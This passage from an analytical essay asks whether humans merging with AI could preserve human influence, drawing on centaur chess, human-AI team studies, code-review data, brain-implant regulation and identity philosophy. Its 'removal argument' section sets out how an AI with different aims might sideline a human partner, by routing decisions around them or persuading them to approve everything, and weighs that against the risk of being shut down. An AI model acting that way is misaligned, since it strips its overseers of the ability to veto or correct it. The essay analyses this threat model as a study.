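None of these premises depends on what the AI wants, so the argument works even if no AI is hostile. The less capable partner limits what the pair can do, and once the AI passes human ability, that partner is the person. The AI thinks faster, and it may come to use concepts it must translate into human ones before the person can judge them. A faster link through an implant would only postpone the point at which the person becomes the limit.

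Suppose that a merged group and an AI-only group start out equal, and that the AI-only group grows twice as fast per cycle. If the merged group doubles each cycle, for instance, its rival quadruples. After n cycles, the merged group's share of the total is

1 / (1 + 2ⁿ)

After five cycles that is 1/33, or about 3%. If the AI-only group's growth factor is just 10% larger, 1.1 replaces 2 in the formula.

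| Cycles | Merged share, rival grows twice as fast | Merged share, rival grows 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 48% |
| 2 | 20% | 45% |
| 5 | 3% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 28% |

The smaller advantage only delays the result, taking about 36 cycles to reduce the merged group's share to 3%. The merged group could still grow as its share fell. If it doubled every cycle, it would be 32 times its original size after five. It would be in danger only if both groups needed something scarce, such as land or electricity, and the richer group could outbid it.

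### The removal argument

The removal argument also has four premises:

1. The AI's aims differ from its partner's.
2. The partner can block or change what it does.
3. The AI pursues its aims hard enough to treat this interference as a cost worth eliminating.
4. It has some way to remove the partner, and would lose less by doing so than the interference costs it.

In the earlier example of the valley, the AI scored data centres at 6 and farmland at 2, so a partner's veto of the data centres lowers its score by 4 points. The AI would gain by removing the partner unless the partner's help was worth more than 4 points elsewhere or the attempt was too risky. If the attempt had an even chance of success, and the AI would lose more than 4 points by failing, perhaps because people would shut it down, it would do better to accept the veto.

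An AI could remove the human part without violence, by routing decisions around the person or persuading them to approve everything. niplav concludes that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned or is not a maximiser (a system that pushes its score as high as it can). The second possibility is a gap in the argument, because an AI with modest aims might tolerate a lot of interference. But niplav adds that nobody has worked out exactly how to specify such a system.

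Both arguments apply most strongly to a human partner with real influence, meaning that the results would be different if that person wanted something different. Someone who signs whatever the AI produces takes little time and blocks nothing, so neither competition nor the AI's aims give much reason to remove them. But a merger that keeps such a person has not protected their values, because they have no influence over the results.

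### Chess teams

Chess players have long tested the competition argument. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played a match in which both players could consult a computer. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the aim was "a synthesis of the best of man and machine".

Eight "freestyle" chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008 were open to people, programs and mixed teams, which players call centaurs. The best programs were already stronger than any human, but *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently took first place. Two American amateurs running three computers won the first tournament. According to Collins, in *Garry Kasparov’s Deep Thinking*, Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine beats a strong player with a machine if the weak player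 has a better process.

It is less clear how much the humans contributed. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later chess engine to grade 850 performances from these tournaments and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. The freestyle events produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the engine's preferred move. However, the freestyle players' mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers'.

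Whatever advantage centaurs (teams of humans and computers) had over chess engines alone seems to have faded. At a freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine finished first and the best centaur third. The matter was not quite settled, since Kasparov said that year that a centaur with the right operator could still beat the best computers.

Correspondence chess should suit a slow partner better, because players have days to think about each move and may use any engine they like. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* how he used to beat opponents who had engines too. In one game, the engines of the time recommended castling, which would have left him a pawn ahead in an ending he could not win. He instead found a rook move that led to a winning ending too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate.

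Edwards says that engines based on neural networks changed this in about two years. He won his title with a score of plus two, including one win that came from a clerical error, whereas Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with plus twelve. According to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), the 34th final began in December 2024, and by August 2026 players had finished 54% of the games, all of them draws.

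The draws do not prove that the humans contribute nothing. Better play generally produces more draws, as The Spectator Australia points out, and engines playing each other draw even more often than human champions do. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* describes opening research as joint work between player and engine, though it is also recommending a database to them. But if players still add something, their opponents can evidently neutralise it.

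Shoresh and Loewenstein used a simulated chess team to study what happens to the human contribution. One member, Maia, had learned to imitate strong amateurs, and the other, Leela, had learned only by playing against itself. When they disagreed about a move, a manager chose between them. When the two members were nearly equal in strength, the better one alone scored 0.40 against a third engine, where 1 means winning every game. The team scored up to 0.50 with a chess expert as manager, and 0.54 with a manager that had learned from experience which member to trust in which position.

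As Leela became stronger, these gains shrank and then vanished. But an "oracle" manager, which could simulate how each choice would turn out against that particular opponent, improved even very unequal teams. It chose the weaker member's move only occasionally, when the choice mattered a great deal. So the humanlike player still had good moves to offer, but no manager could identify them without the oracle's unfair knowledge.

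### Other tasks

Experiments in other fields show much the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, in Hedges' g (the effect size d corrected for small samples), but 0.23 worse than the better partner alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were the better partner, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

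Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the papers and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 of them. AI help improved people's performance, with an effect size of 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a test of the AI alone, and in those, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of 0.35. Results varied widely between experiments. Peer-reviewed studies also lag behind the technology, so many of the AI systems tested were weaker than today's.

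Four comparisons show the range. One study in the 2024 analysis provides two of them, having used the same design and an equally accurate AI for two tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides the third. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the fourth, a trial with 50 physicians.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
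|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Questions on knowledge, long documents and deception | 50% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Diagnosing written cases | 74% | about 90% | 76% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI, while people who are bad at it often overrule the AI when it is right. The second group could avoid these mistakes by always accepting the AI's answer, but then they would no longer be making any of the decisions.

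Xu and colleagues tried to solve this by using the human answer only when the AI was unsure of its own. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the better answer could have raised accuracy by almost nine points. The actual gain was 0.4 points, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. In another test, people saw the AI's two best answers to questions it found hard. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%, mainly because they accepted correct suggestions rather than because they caught errors. The participants were online volunteers and the AI was a small model, GPT-5-mini. Experts might catch more errors, although a stronger AI would also make fewer.

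More practice with an AI may not help. A good AI produces long runs of accurate outputs, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that people become less vigilant after such runs.

### Choosing experiments

Perhaps people could keep the judgement and leave the execution to AI. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recommend moving people towards specifying and checking work. They list lasting human advantages, including staying reliable over long projects, handling new kinds of problems and knowing when one is wrong. In one comparison they cite, AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours for a research task, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. However, much of their evidence is from 2023 to 2025.

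In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested judgement in AI research more directly. They gave people and models eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. The person or model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. For the human baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and took the best attempt at each problem.

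Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as that baseline to reach the same score. Its efficiency was 2.3 times the experts', with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn allowed for salaries, having an expert guide the model for two and a half hours would more than double the cost of its attempt.

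This is strong evidence that AI can now exceed experts at one kind of judgement. But Jaffe and Sherburn did not test experts and the model together, so their result doesn't show that an expert would add nothing. The strongest experts were better at telling a real improvement from random variation, for example, so a model might benefit from their advice.

The problems also came with a clear score to improve. When the team hid how the scoring worked on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance. TasteVal does not measure skill at choosing which problems are worth solving, and people may be better at that. People showed no special inventiveness on these problems, though, since none of the submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, human or AI, contained a component that was new to the literature.

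### Reviewing code

In a company, people also have to keep up with the amount of work an AI produces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts them. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

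The number of changes tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while reviewers still approved about half without comment. The typical reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled while their commented reviews stayed at about three a month, though a reviewer may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment.

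The company came to rely less on its reviewers because there was more work than they could handle, and nobody had to plot against them. It did not have to reverse changes more often, which suggests that it lost little by relying on them less. He and his colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and long-term maintenance problems. But if the damage doesn't show up in the figures a company tracks, the company has no reason to bring its reviewers back.

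The evidence from open-source projects is similar but less clear. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) finds no recorded review for 61% of agent-written changes in popular projects, though some maintainers may have read them without recording it. In projects related to AI research, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that other people reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from contributors who run fleets of agents. The rate for these same contributors was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so automation can explain only part of the gap between them and everyone else.

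Reviewers can also use AI to keep up. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) finds that 79% used AI to understand a change or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which parts of a change to focus on. The paper does not find that AI review removes the strain of the higher volume. When an AI chooses what the reviewer looks at, it gains another way to influence the reviewer's judgement.

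All this evidence concerns competition. It doesn't show whether an AI with different aims would remove its human partner, because the experimenters and managers decided the human's role. The closest historical parallel to such a removal is the British in India, who excluded their mixed-race sons once they needed Indian allies less.

### Reasons the human part might persist

**Laws that require human decisions.** A law can forbid AI-only groups from doing certain work, however much better they are at it, for example by requiring a judge or doctor to approve each decision. That requirement alone guarantees that a person is present, but not that they have any influence. At the company He and colleagues studied, a silent approval would have satisfied a rule that a human must approve every change. To have influence, the person needs time to examine the decision, information that doesn't all come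 from the AI, and freedom to refuse without being punished for delay. The law would also have to survive competition from rivals in countries without one. Rules that sacrifice some advantage can last a long time, as the Mamluks' exclusion of their sons did, but that rule suited the people who had the power to change it.

**Human ownership.** People could own AI-only companies without working in them. In an essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball imagines everyone as the chief executive of a vast AI workforce, limited mainly by the quality and number of their goals. This is probably the best reply to the competition argument, because an owner doesn't have to be good at the work. It preserves real influence if owners can understand and redirect what the workforce does, but Ball admits that the AI systems might interact in ways that "escape our detailed understanding".

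Human owners also have expenses, which would slow the growth of their AI workforce. Suppose two AI workforces start at equal size and double every cycle, but one has human owners who withdraw a fifth of its assets each time. That workforce would grow by a factor of 1.6 per cycle instead of 2, and its share of the combined total would fall from half to about a quarter in five cycles. Ownership also gives little protection against an AI willing to remove its human partner, because it depends on courts and on AI systems that obey them.

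**Comparative advantage.** Economists point out that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 100 analyses or write 10 letters, while a person can do one analysis or write one letter. To write one letter, the AI gives up ten analyses, while the person gives up only one. If the person writes a letter in exchange for five analyses, both gain.

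In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues find better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that the division may not be the cause. But the AI gains from dividing work this way only while its own time is scarce. If running another copy costs less than the person's food and rent, the person can't live on what the trade pays, even if the trade is still worth making. Checking and explaining the work can also use up the gain. At best, then, comparative advantage keeps people involved, with whatever influence they get from being able to refuse the work.

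**Tacit knowledge.** People know many things that they can't write down, such as how a patient looks just before getting worse. Ball suggests that closer fusion would let AI use this knowledge. As long as an AI depends on it, the person has influence, because they can withhold it or decide how to apply it. But every use gives the AI an example to learn from. Ball's proposal would speed this up, since a device that reads the person's knowledge directly could also record it. The person would then keep their influence only if they kept learning things the AI did not yet know.

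**Consumers who prefer people.** Chess engines have been far stronger than people for years, but people still prefer to watch other people play. According to The New Atlantis, the chess world followed Magnus Carlsen's championship match in London in November 2018 while stronger programs played each other online. People also like to take part. Tani reports that entries for the preliminary rounds of the correspondence championship rose by about 23% in 2026, despite the many draws. Such preferences could preserve a great deal of human work in sport, art, teaching and care. People would make real decisions within these activities, but a chess champion has no say over how engines develop. In the rest of the economy, customers' preferences would preserve human influence only if the customers were still human, had money to spend, and could tell when a person had made the decision.

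**An aligned AI that values its partner** would not want to remove the person, so this is the only one of these replies that fully answers the removal argument. Whether the person keeps any influence depends on what the AI values. If it values the person's right to decide, it will accept some decisions it disagrees with. If it cares only about their comfort, it may keep them like the house cat that Musk mentioned, safe and well fed but with no say in decisions.

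Alignment alone would not answer the competition argument. An aligned AI that waits for its human partner's decisions may still lose to one that doesn't wait. It would need a lead large enough to withstand the delay, or an agreement that kept faster systems from taking advantage of it.

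## Assumptions about timing, access and identity

A merger would protect people only if it began while AI still needed them. Once AI no longer needed people, it would have little reason to accept their terms. The safety argument also works only if many people merge, and most of them would presumably want to survive the merger.

### From a trial to healthy users

In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink's LINK trial for people with ALS. The planned follow-up is 24 months after implantation, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). The FDA's review can take another 12 to 18 months, a US commission found, as Hu Dingkun reported in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The dates below assume that recruitment takes a year and that healthy users would need a second trial as long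 as the first.

| Step | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Last participant receives an implant | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| Follow-up ends | 24 months | End of 2029 |
| FDA decides on patients with ALS | 12–18 months | End of 2030 to mid-2031 |
| FDA decides on healthy users | Another 4 to 4½ years | End of 2034 to end of 2035 |

This rough guess could be too early or too late. The FDA might accept results from before the full 24 months. It also has a programme that speeds up the review of devices for severely disabling conditions, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024). But *Brain implant rivalry* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites an average of more than 11 years for new neurological treatments to reach approval. Counting from Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024, that would mean approval in 2035, and only for patients.

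Implants are harder to justify for healthy people, because regulators weigh the risk of surgery against the benefit to the user. An implant can let a paralysed person use a computer, but at present speeds someone with working hands would type faster on a keyboard. GAO reports that the risks of brain surgery limit implant trials to people with severe disabilities. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that the published studies are small, sometimes share participants, and often lack complete long-term follow-up. Tu advises against treating any type of implanted interface as generally safe.

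A rich enthusiast might get an implant early by finding a willing surgeon soon after Neuralink's first approval, or by going abroad. American doctors may use an approved device for a purpose the FDA has not approved, as eye surgeons did when they performed LASIK for several years in the 1990s. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026) notes that China became the first country to approve a brain implant for commercial use, in March 2026. Chu (2026), in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, identifies it as Neuracle's Neural Electronic Opportunity. The device is meant to restore hand movement after spinal cord injuries, so it too is some way from merging a person with AI.

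Someone who merged early could also be stuck with an old device while later users got a better one. Vance points out that Noland Arbaugh's implant was by definition the worst one Neuralink would ever make. Implants can scar the brain, and GAO says it is not known whether the scarring would prevent a replacement or make it work less well.

### The time that AI forecasts leave

Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and the merger to come around 2045, which leaves sixteen years in which AI is at least our equal and most of us have not merged. Other forecasts vary widely. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues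 published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research within about two years.

The survey's middle date would leave time for healthy people to get implants, while the scenario would leave none. But the survey is old, and its later dates are harder to believe now that a model chooses AI experiments more efficiently than human experts. More advanced AI might speed up implant design, but it would not shorten a two-year follow-up.

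An AI could surpass people at thinking and still need them to build chip factories and keep the power on. A merger has to happen before that dependence ends, and that end may come some years after human-level AI. This gives merger advocates more time than forecasts of human-level AI suggest, but it is hard to say how much.

Scott Alexander expects merging to come too late to give people an advantage over AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he allows that merged people might outperform both ordinary people and AI for a while, as teams of humans and computers did in chess for about ten years. But merging would mean rewiring every part of the brain, and he expects that period to be over by the time anyone can do it. Some eccentric rich people might still merge, which would leave them "slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else".

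This argument is convincing if the purpose of merging is to stay competitive. But if the purpose is to give an AI human aims, a slow human partner might still be worth having, as long as the AI acquired those aims before it could do without the partner.

### Whether ordinary devices are enough

Dean Ball responded to the timing problem in an early-2024 essay in Hyperdimensional by suggesting that merging may not require surgery. His earphones sample the noise around him many times a second and adjust how much of a siren or a jackhammer he hears. He calls them "a new co-producer of the movie that goes on in my mind". He expected similar consumer devices to eventually read brain activity, and perhaps stimulate the brain.

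GAO is less optimistic about headsets. Consumer models often have fewer sensors than research models, and some researchers attribute the headsets' supposed benefits to a placebo effect. GAO considers voice and gesture controls more likely than headsets to extend what people can do in the near term.

If Clark and Chalmers are right about the extended mind, a phone might be enough to merge with AI. Erler and Müller imagine a man named Theodore who always has an AI moral adviser with him and accepts its advice without hesitation. On the extended-mind view, Theodore is reasoning about ethics whenever the adviser is. Erler and Müller find this argument vulnerable because the view is controversial. They also think that someone who could only repeat an adviser's reasons would have failed to develop an important part of himself.

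Ordinary devices solve the timing problem, since hundreds of millions of people already have them, but they leave out the most difficult step. Relying on the adviser has changed Theodore, but the adviser still has whatever aims its developer trained into it.

### If only a few people merge

Intermarriage changed whole populations because it became common. In the earlier model of mixed marriages, the trait spread from 5% of people to a majority in 16 generations of random marriage. It would take nearly 1,500 generations if 99% of people always married within their own group.

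People and AI would not need generations to influence each other, but the safety argument still depends on how many people merge. Altman wanted "one team", but if 1% of people merged, the other 99% would still be a separate species, and they would now face an AI with human allies. Musk hoped that merging would spread power widely, which assumed billions of users. Neuralink now has just over 30 users, and if that number doubled every year, it would take about 25 years to reach a billion.

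A critic in Truthdig doubts that most people would ever get the chance to merge with AI, because the billionaires who controlled superintelligence would have no reason to share it. But profit could be a reason, since technology companies often make more money by selling to everyone, and chatbots have spread very fast. Implants are different because brain surgery is expensive, and NSCEB notes that Medicare, the US public insurance for older and some disabled people, has no active coverage for them. Even free implants could work better for some people than for others. Erler and Müller mention differences in "BCI literacy", some of which come from the brain activity that a device has to read.

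A small merged group could still have a great deal of power, as the Mamluk corps did in Egypt. If a merged elite passed its own values on to an AI, other people might have good reason to object to those values.

### Refusing to merge

Ball believes that each person should decide whether and how to merge. He is sceptical of regulating it early, because regulation tends to reduce people's options and is hard to undo. He also hopes that people will be able to opt out for medical, family or religious reasons, but he doubts this will be possible, and that worries him most. He writes that "those who merge are likely to outcompete those who do not", perhaps to a comical degree. Since markets would not protect people who refused, he concludes that government would eventually have to.

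This conclusion fits awkwardly with the rest of Hyperdimensional's essay, which denies that the US government has any special moral authority over the matter. The conclusion also has a practical problem, because many lawmakers might have merged by the time people who refused to merge needed protection.

A law can forbid open compulsion. Since 2006, for example, Wisconsin has banned requiring anyone to have a microchip implanted. But an employer could obey such a law and still hire whichever applicant worked fastest. Many women had no choice about the unions that followed conquest, and a person who would lose their living by refusing to merge has only a limited choice.

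Erler and Müller expect the pressure to accept implants to be strongest in the armed forces, where people have to obey orders. They think civilians are more likely to face pressure to wear a headset than to accept an implant. Some Chinese schools have already tried a BrainCo headband that is supposed to show teachers how well each pupil is paying attention. Erler and Müller suggest that compulsory headsets at work may be no worse in principle than compulsory training, though the headsets might threaten workers' privacy or their freedom from interference with their brains. People might also find constant monitoring oppressive, and they may be less creative if their minds never wander.

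### Dependence on the company

Anyone who merged would also depend on the company that ran the machine half. GAO describes trial participants who had their implants removed because nobody would pay for support after the trial. Others kept the hardware but could no longer use it outside a laboratory. Even an implant that is no longer used can prevent someone from having an MRI scan. Common technical standards might let another company take over repairs, but GAO's experts knew of no authority that could make a trial's organisers keep caring for participants.

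Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy, had an implant that warned her when a seizure was likely, and she came to regard it as part of herself. Its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money. She and her husband tried to buy the device but failed, and surgeons removed it. Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook discuss the case in *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023). Leggett's implant only gave warnings, and losing an implant that helped a person plan or remember could be worse.

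Erler and Müller point out that a company that stayed in business might program an AI adviser to favour its own interests or those of its partners. A user could agree to this unknowingly, since more than 90% of internet users accept terms they have not read, according to surveys the two cite. Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers convened by the hospital group Mass General Brigham proposed a better form of consent in August 2026. Doctors would explain what data an implant captures, where the data goes, who can use it and what rights the patient has. This would help a patient choose a device, but doctors could not tell them what the company's software would be like in ten years.

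### The law on neural data

In the United States, the protection of brain data depends on who collects it. GAO gives the example of a child who speaks through a wearable interface. The health-privacy law HIPAA applies when a speech therapist records what the child says, but generally not when the child uses the same device for video games at home. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against unfair or deceptive practices in that case. As of December 2024, the country had no comprehensive federal privacy law.

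Colorado extended its privacy law to neural data in 2024, and a California amendment that took effect in January 2025 classes it as sensitive personal information. Montana and Connecticut passed their own laws in 2025. But Colorado's law covers biological data only if someone uses it, or means to use it, to identify a person, and California's excludes anything a company infers from other kinds of information. A chatbot that infers a user's mood from their typing therefore collects no neural data under California law, even if its inference is as accurate as an implant's.

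Chile went further in 2021 by adding protection for brain activity to its constitution. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data its headset had recorded from a former senator. China had no privacy or security rules specific to neural data as of September 2026, according to the commission analysis that Bettelheim and Owens report.

Stricter rules would make it harder for developers to improve their decoders, because they use brain data to do so. Ball still supports stronger protection, and asks what a subpoena or a search warrant should look like once companies hold records of people's thoughts. These privacy laws mainly govern what a company may collect, keep and share. They would do much less to stop a machine from influencing a user who had agreed to let it read their brain.

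### A model of implants and brain organoids

Kenta Kitamura's model in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* shows how capacity, identity and consent might conflict. The user can add an implant, an organoid (living brain tissue grown from stem cells), or both.

Kitamura writes the natural brain's capacity as Φ and assumes that, with good enough engineering, either addition could be as large as the user liked. Identity risk depends only on the size of the organoid, rising from zero as the organoid grows. A user with both additions needs a smaller organoid to reach a given capacity, and so runs less risk than a user with an organoid alone.

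For consent, Kitamura assumes that any thinking that makes consent valid has to happen in the user's own brain. With an implant, the amount of such thinking is g(Φ, I), where I is the flow of information between brain and machine and g rises with both. The brain has to process that flow, so I cannot exceed Φ, and therefore

g(Φ, I) ≤ g(Φ, Φ)

A more powerful computer does not raise this limit. An organoid does, because Kitamura counts it as part of the user's brain.

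The model then adds an AI whose ability grows exponentially. At first, people can compete with their natural brains. Once the AI surpasses the natural brain, they need an implant, an organoid or both. Later the AI surpasses the most an implant can provide within the limit on consent, and only people with organoids, with or without implants, can compete.

Suppose that a natural brain has a capacity of 1, and that the AI starts at 0.5 and doubles every year. Suppose also that each unit of living brain can give authentic consent to the use of 8 units of total capacity. The AI matches the natural brain after one year and the implant user after four. After ten years it reaches 512, and a person with both an implant and added brain tissue would need 64 brains' worth of living tissue to keep up. That is much less than the 512 needed without an implant, but the identity risk would still be enormous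 and would keep rising as long as the AI improved.

Kitamura's conclusion that the combination balances the risks follows largely from the assumptions. The model measures identity risk only by the size of an organoid, so it assigns none to implants. The man whose brain stimulator gave him a passion for Johnny Cash would therefore score zero. An organoid big enough to remove the limit on consent would also create the greatest identity risk, and if it turned the user into somebody else, it would be unclear whose consent the model was measuring.

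The limit on implants also applies only to people who insist on authentic consent. People willing to let the machine decide would face no limit, and competition would give them a reason to let it. Kitamura acknowledges that the model leaves out how quickly each technology develops, so it cannot show whether organoids or implants would be ready in time.

### Whether the person survives

Philosophers disagree about whether someone could survive having much of their brain replaced. Kurzweil thinks they could. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which persists even though the water is always changing. On this view, a person is a pattern and would survive if artificial parts gradually replaced biological ones.

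David Chalmers made an argument of this kind in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He imagined engineers replacing 1% of a person's brain each month with circuits that work exactly the same way.

1. At the end of each month, he is the same person as he was at the start of it.
2. If that is true of every month, the person after 100 months is the same person as Dave.
3. So the person with the wholly artificial brain is Dave.

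The argument resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, yet eventually no heap is left. Chalmers recognised this, but thought it hard to believe that Dave would stop existing if his stream of consciousness continued throughout. He based his claim that it would continue on an argument he had published in 1995. If Dave's experience faded as the circuits went in, his behaviour would not change, so he would still sincerely report vivid colours that he no longer saw. Chalmers thought it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience.

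Susan Schneider is much more doubtful. Her book *Artificial You* (2019) opens in 2045 at a shop that sells brain enhancements, including one that lets customers share the innermost thoughts of people they love. She worries that a customer who bought enough enhancements might cease to exist and be replaced by someone else. If a person is a pattern, a large enough change to their memory and thinking would end that person, and nobody knows how large the change would have to be.

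Schneider also objects that having the right pattern cannot be enough. If a scanner made a digital copy of someone who was still alive, the copy would have the pattern, but the original would not be in two places at once. Finally, she thinks it is an open question whether microchips can support consciousness. If they can't, replacing the brain tissue responsible for it would leave something that behaved like the person but had no experience. She does not claim to have proved that merging is fatal, but she recommends caution because a mistake might be irreversible.

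Chalmers's argument applies to replacement parts that do exactly what the old ones did, but people would merge with an AI to make their minds work differently. Somebody could therefore accept everything he says about Dave and still refuse to buy anything at Schneider's store. Arbaugh has little to worry about from either argument, because his implant lets him move a cursor and leaves most of his brain as it was.

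### Survival of the person and of human values

A person can survive without their values, and their values can survive without them.

| | Their values survive | Their values are lost |
|---|---|---|
| **The person survives** | An implant user who keeps their old commitments | A convert who comes to reject everything they once believed |
| **The person does not survive** | A mother whose children keep her faith | The last believer in a religion, who dies without passing it on |

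Marriages after a conquest could preserve a language or a religion beyond the couple's deaths, but only in other people. The safety argument for merging with AI likewise requires only that a person's values survive. If merging killed someone but left a successor who cared about the same things, the neighbours would be as safe as before, although the person who died would have been badly cheated. Kurzweil's hope of extending individual lives requires the original person to survive.

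The critic in Truthdig objects instead that digitised humans would no longer be *Homo sapiens*. If everyone became digital, the species would be extinct, even if each person survived and kept their values. That would be a loss only if the species matters apart from its members and what they care about. The critic plainly thinks it does, and adds that most people would not choose to become digital anyway.

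Gradual change could be a risky way to preserve a person's values, even though it seems the safest way to preserve the person. Suppose Dave's new circuits were enhancements rather than exact replacements, and each month he kept 99% of his remaining original values. He would probably not notice each month's change, but after 100 months he would have kept 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the values he started with.
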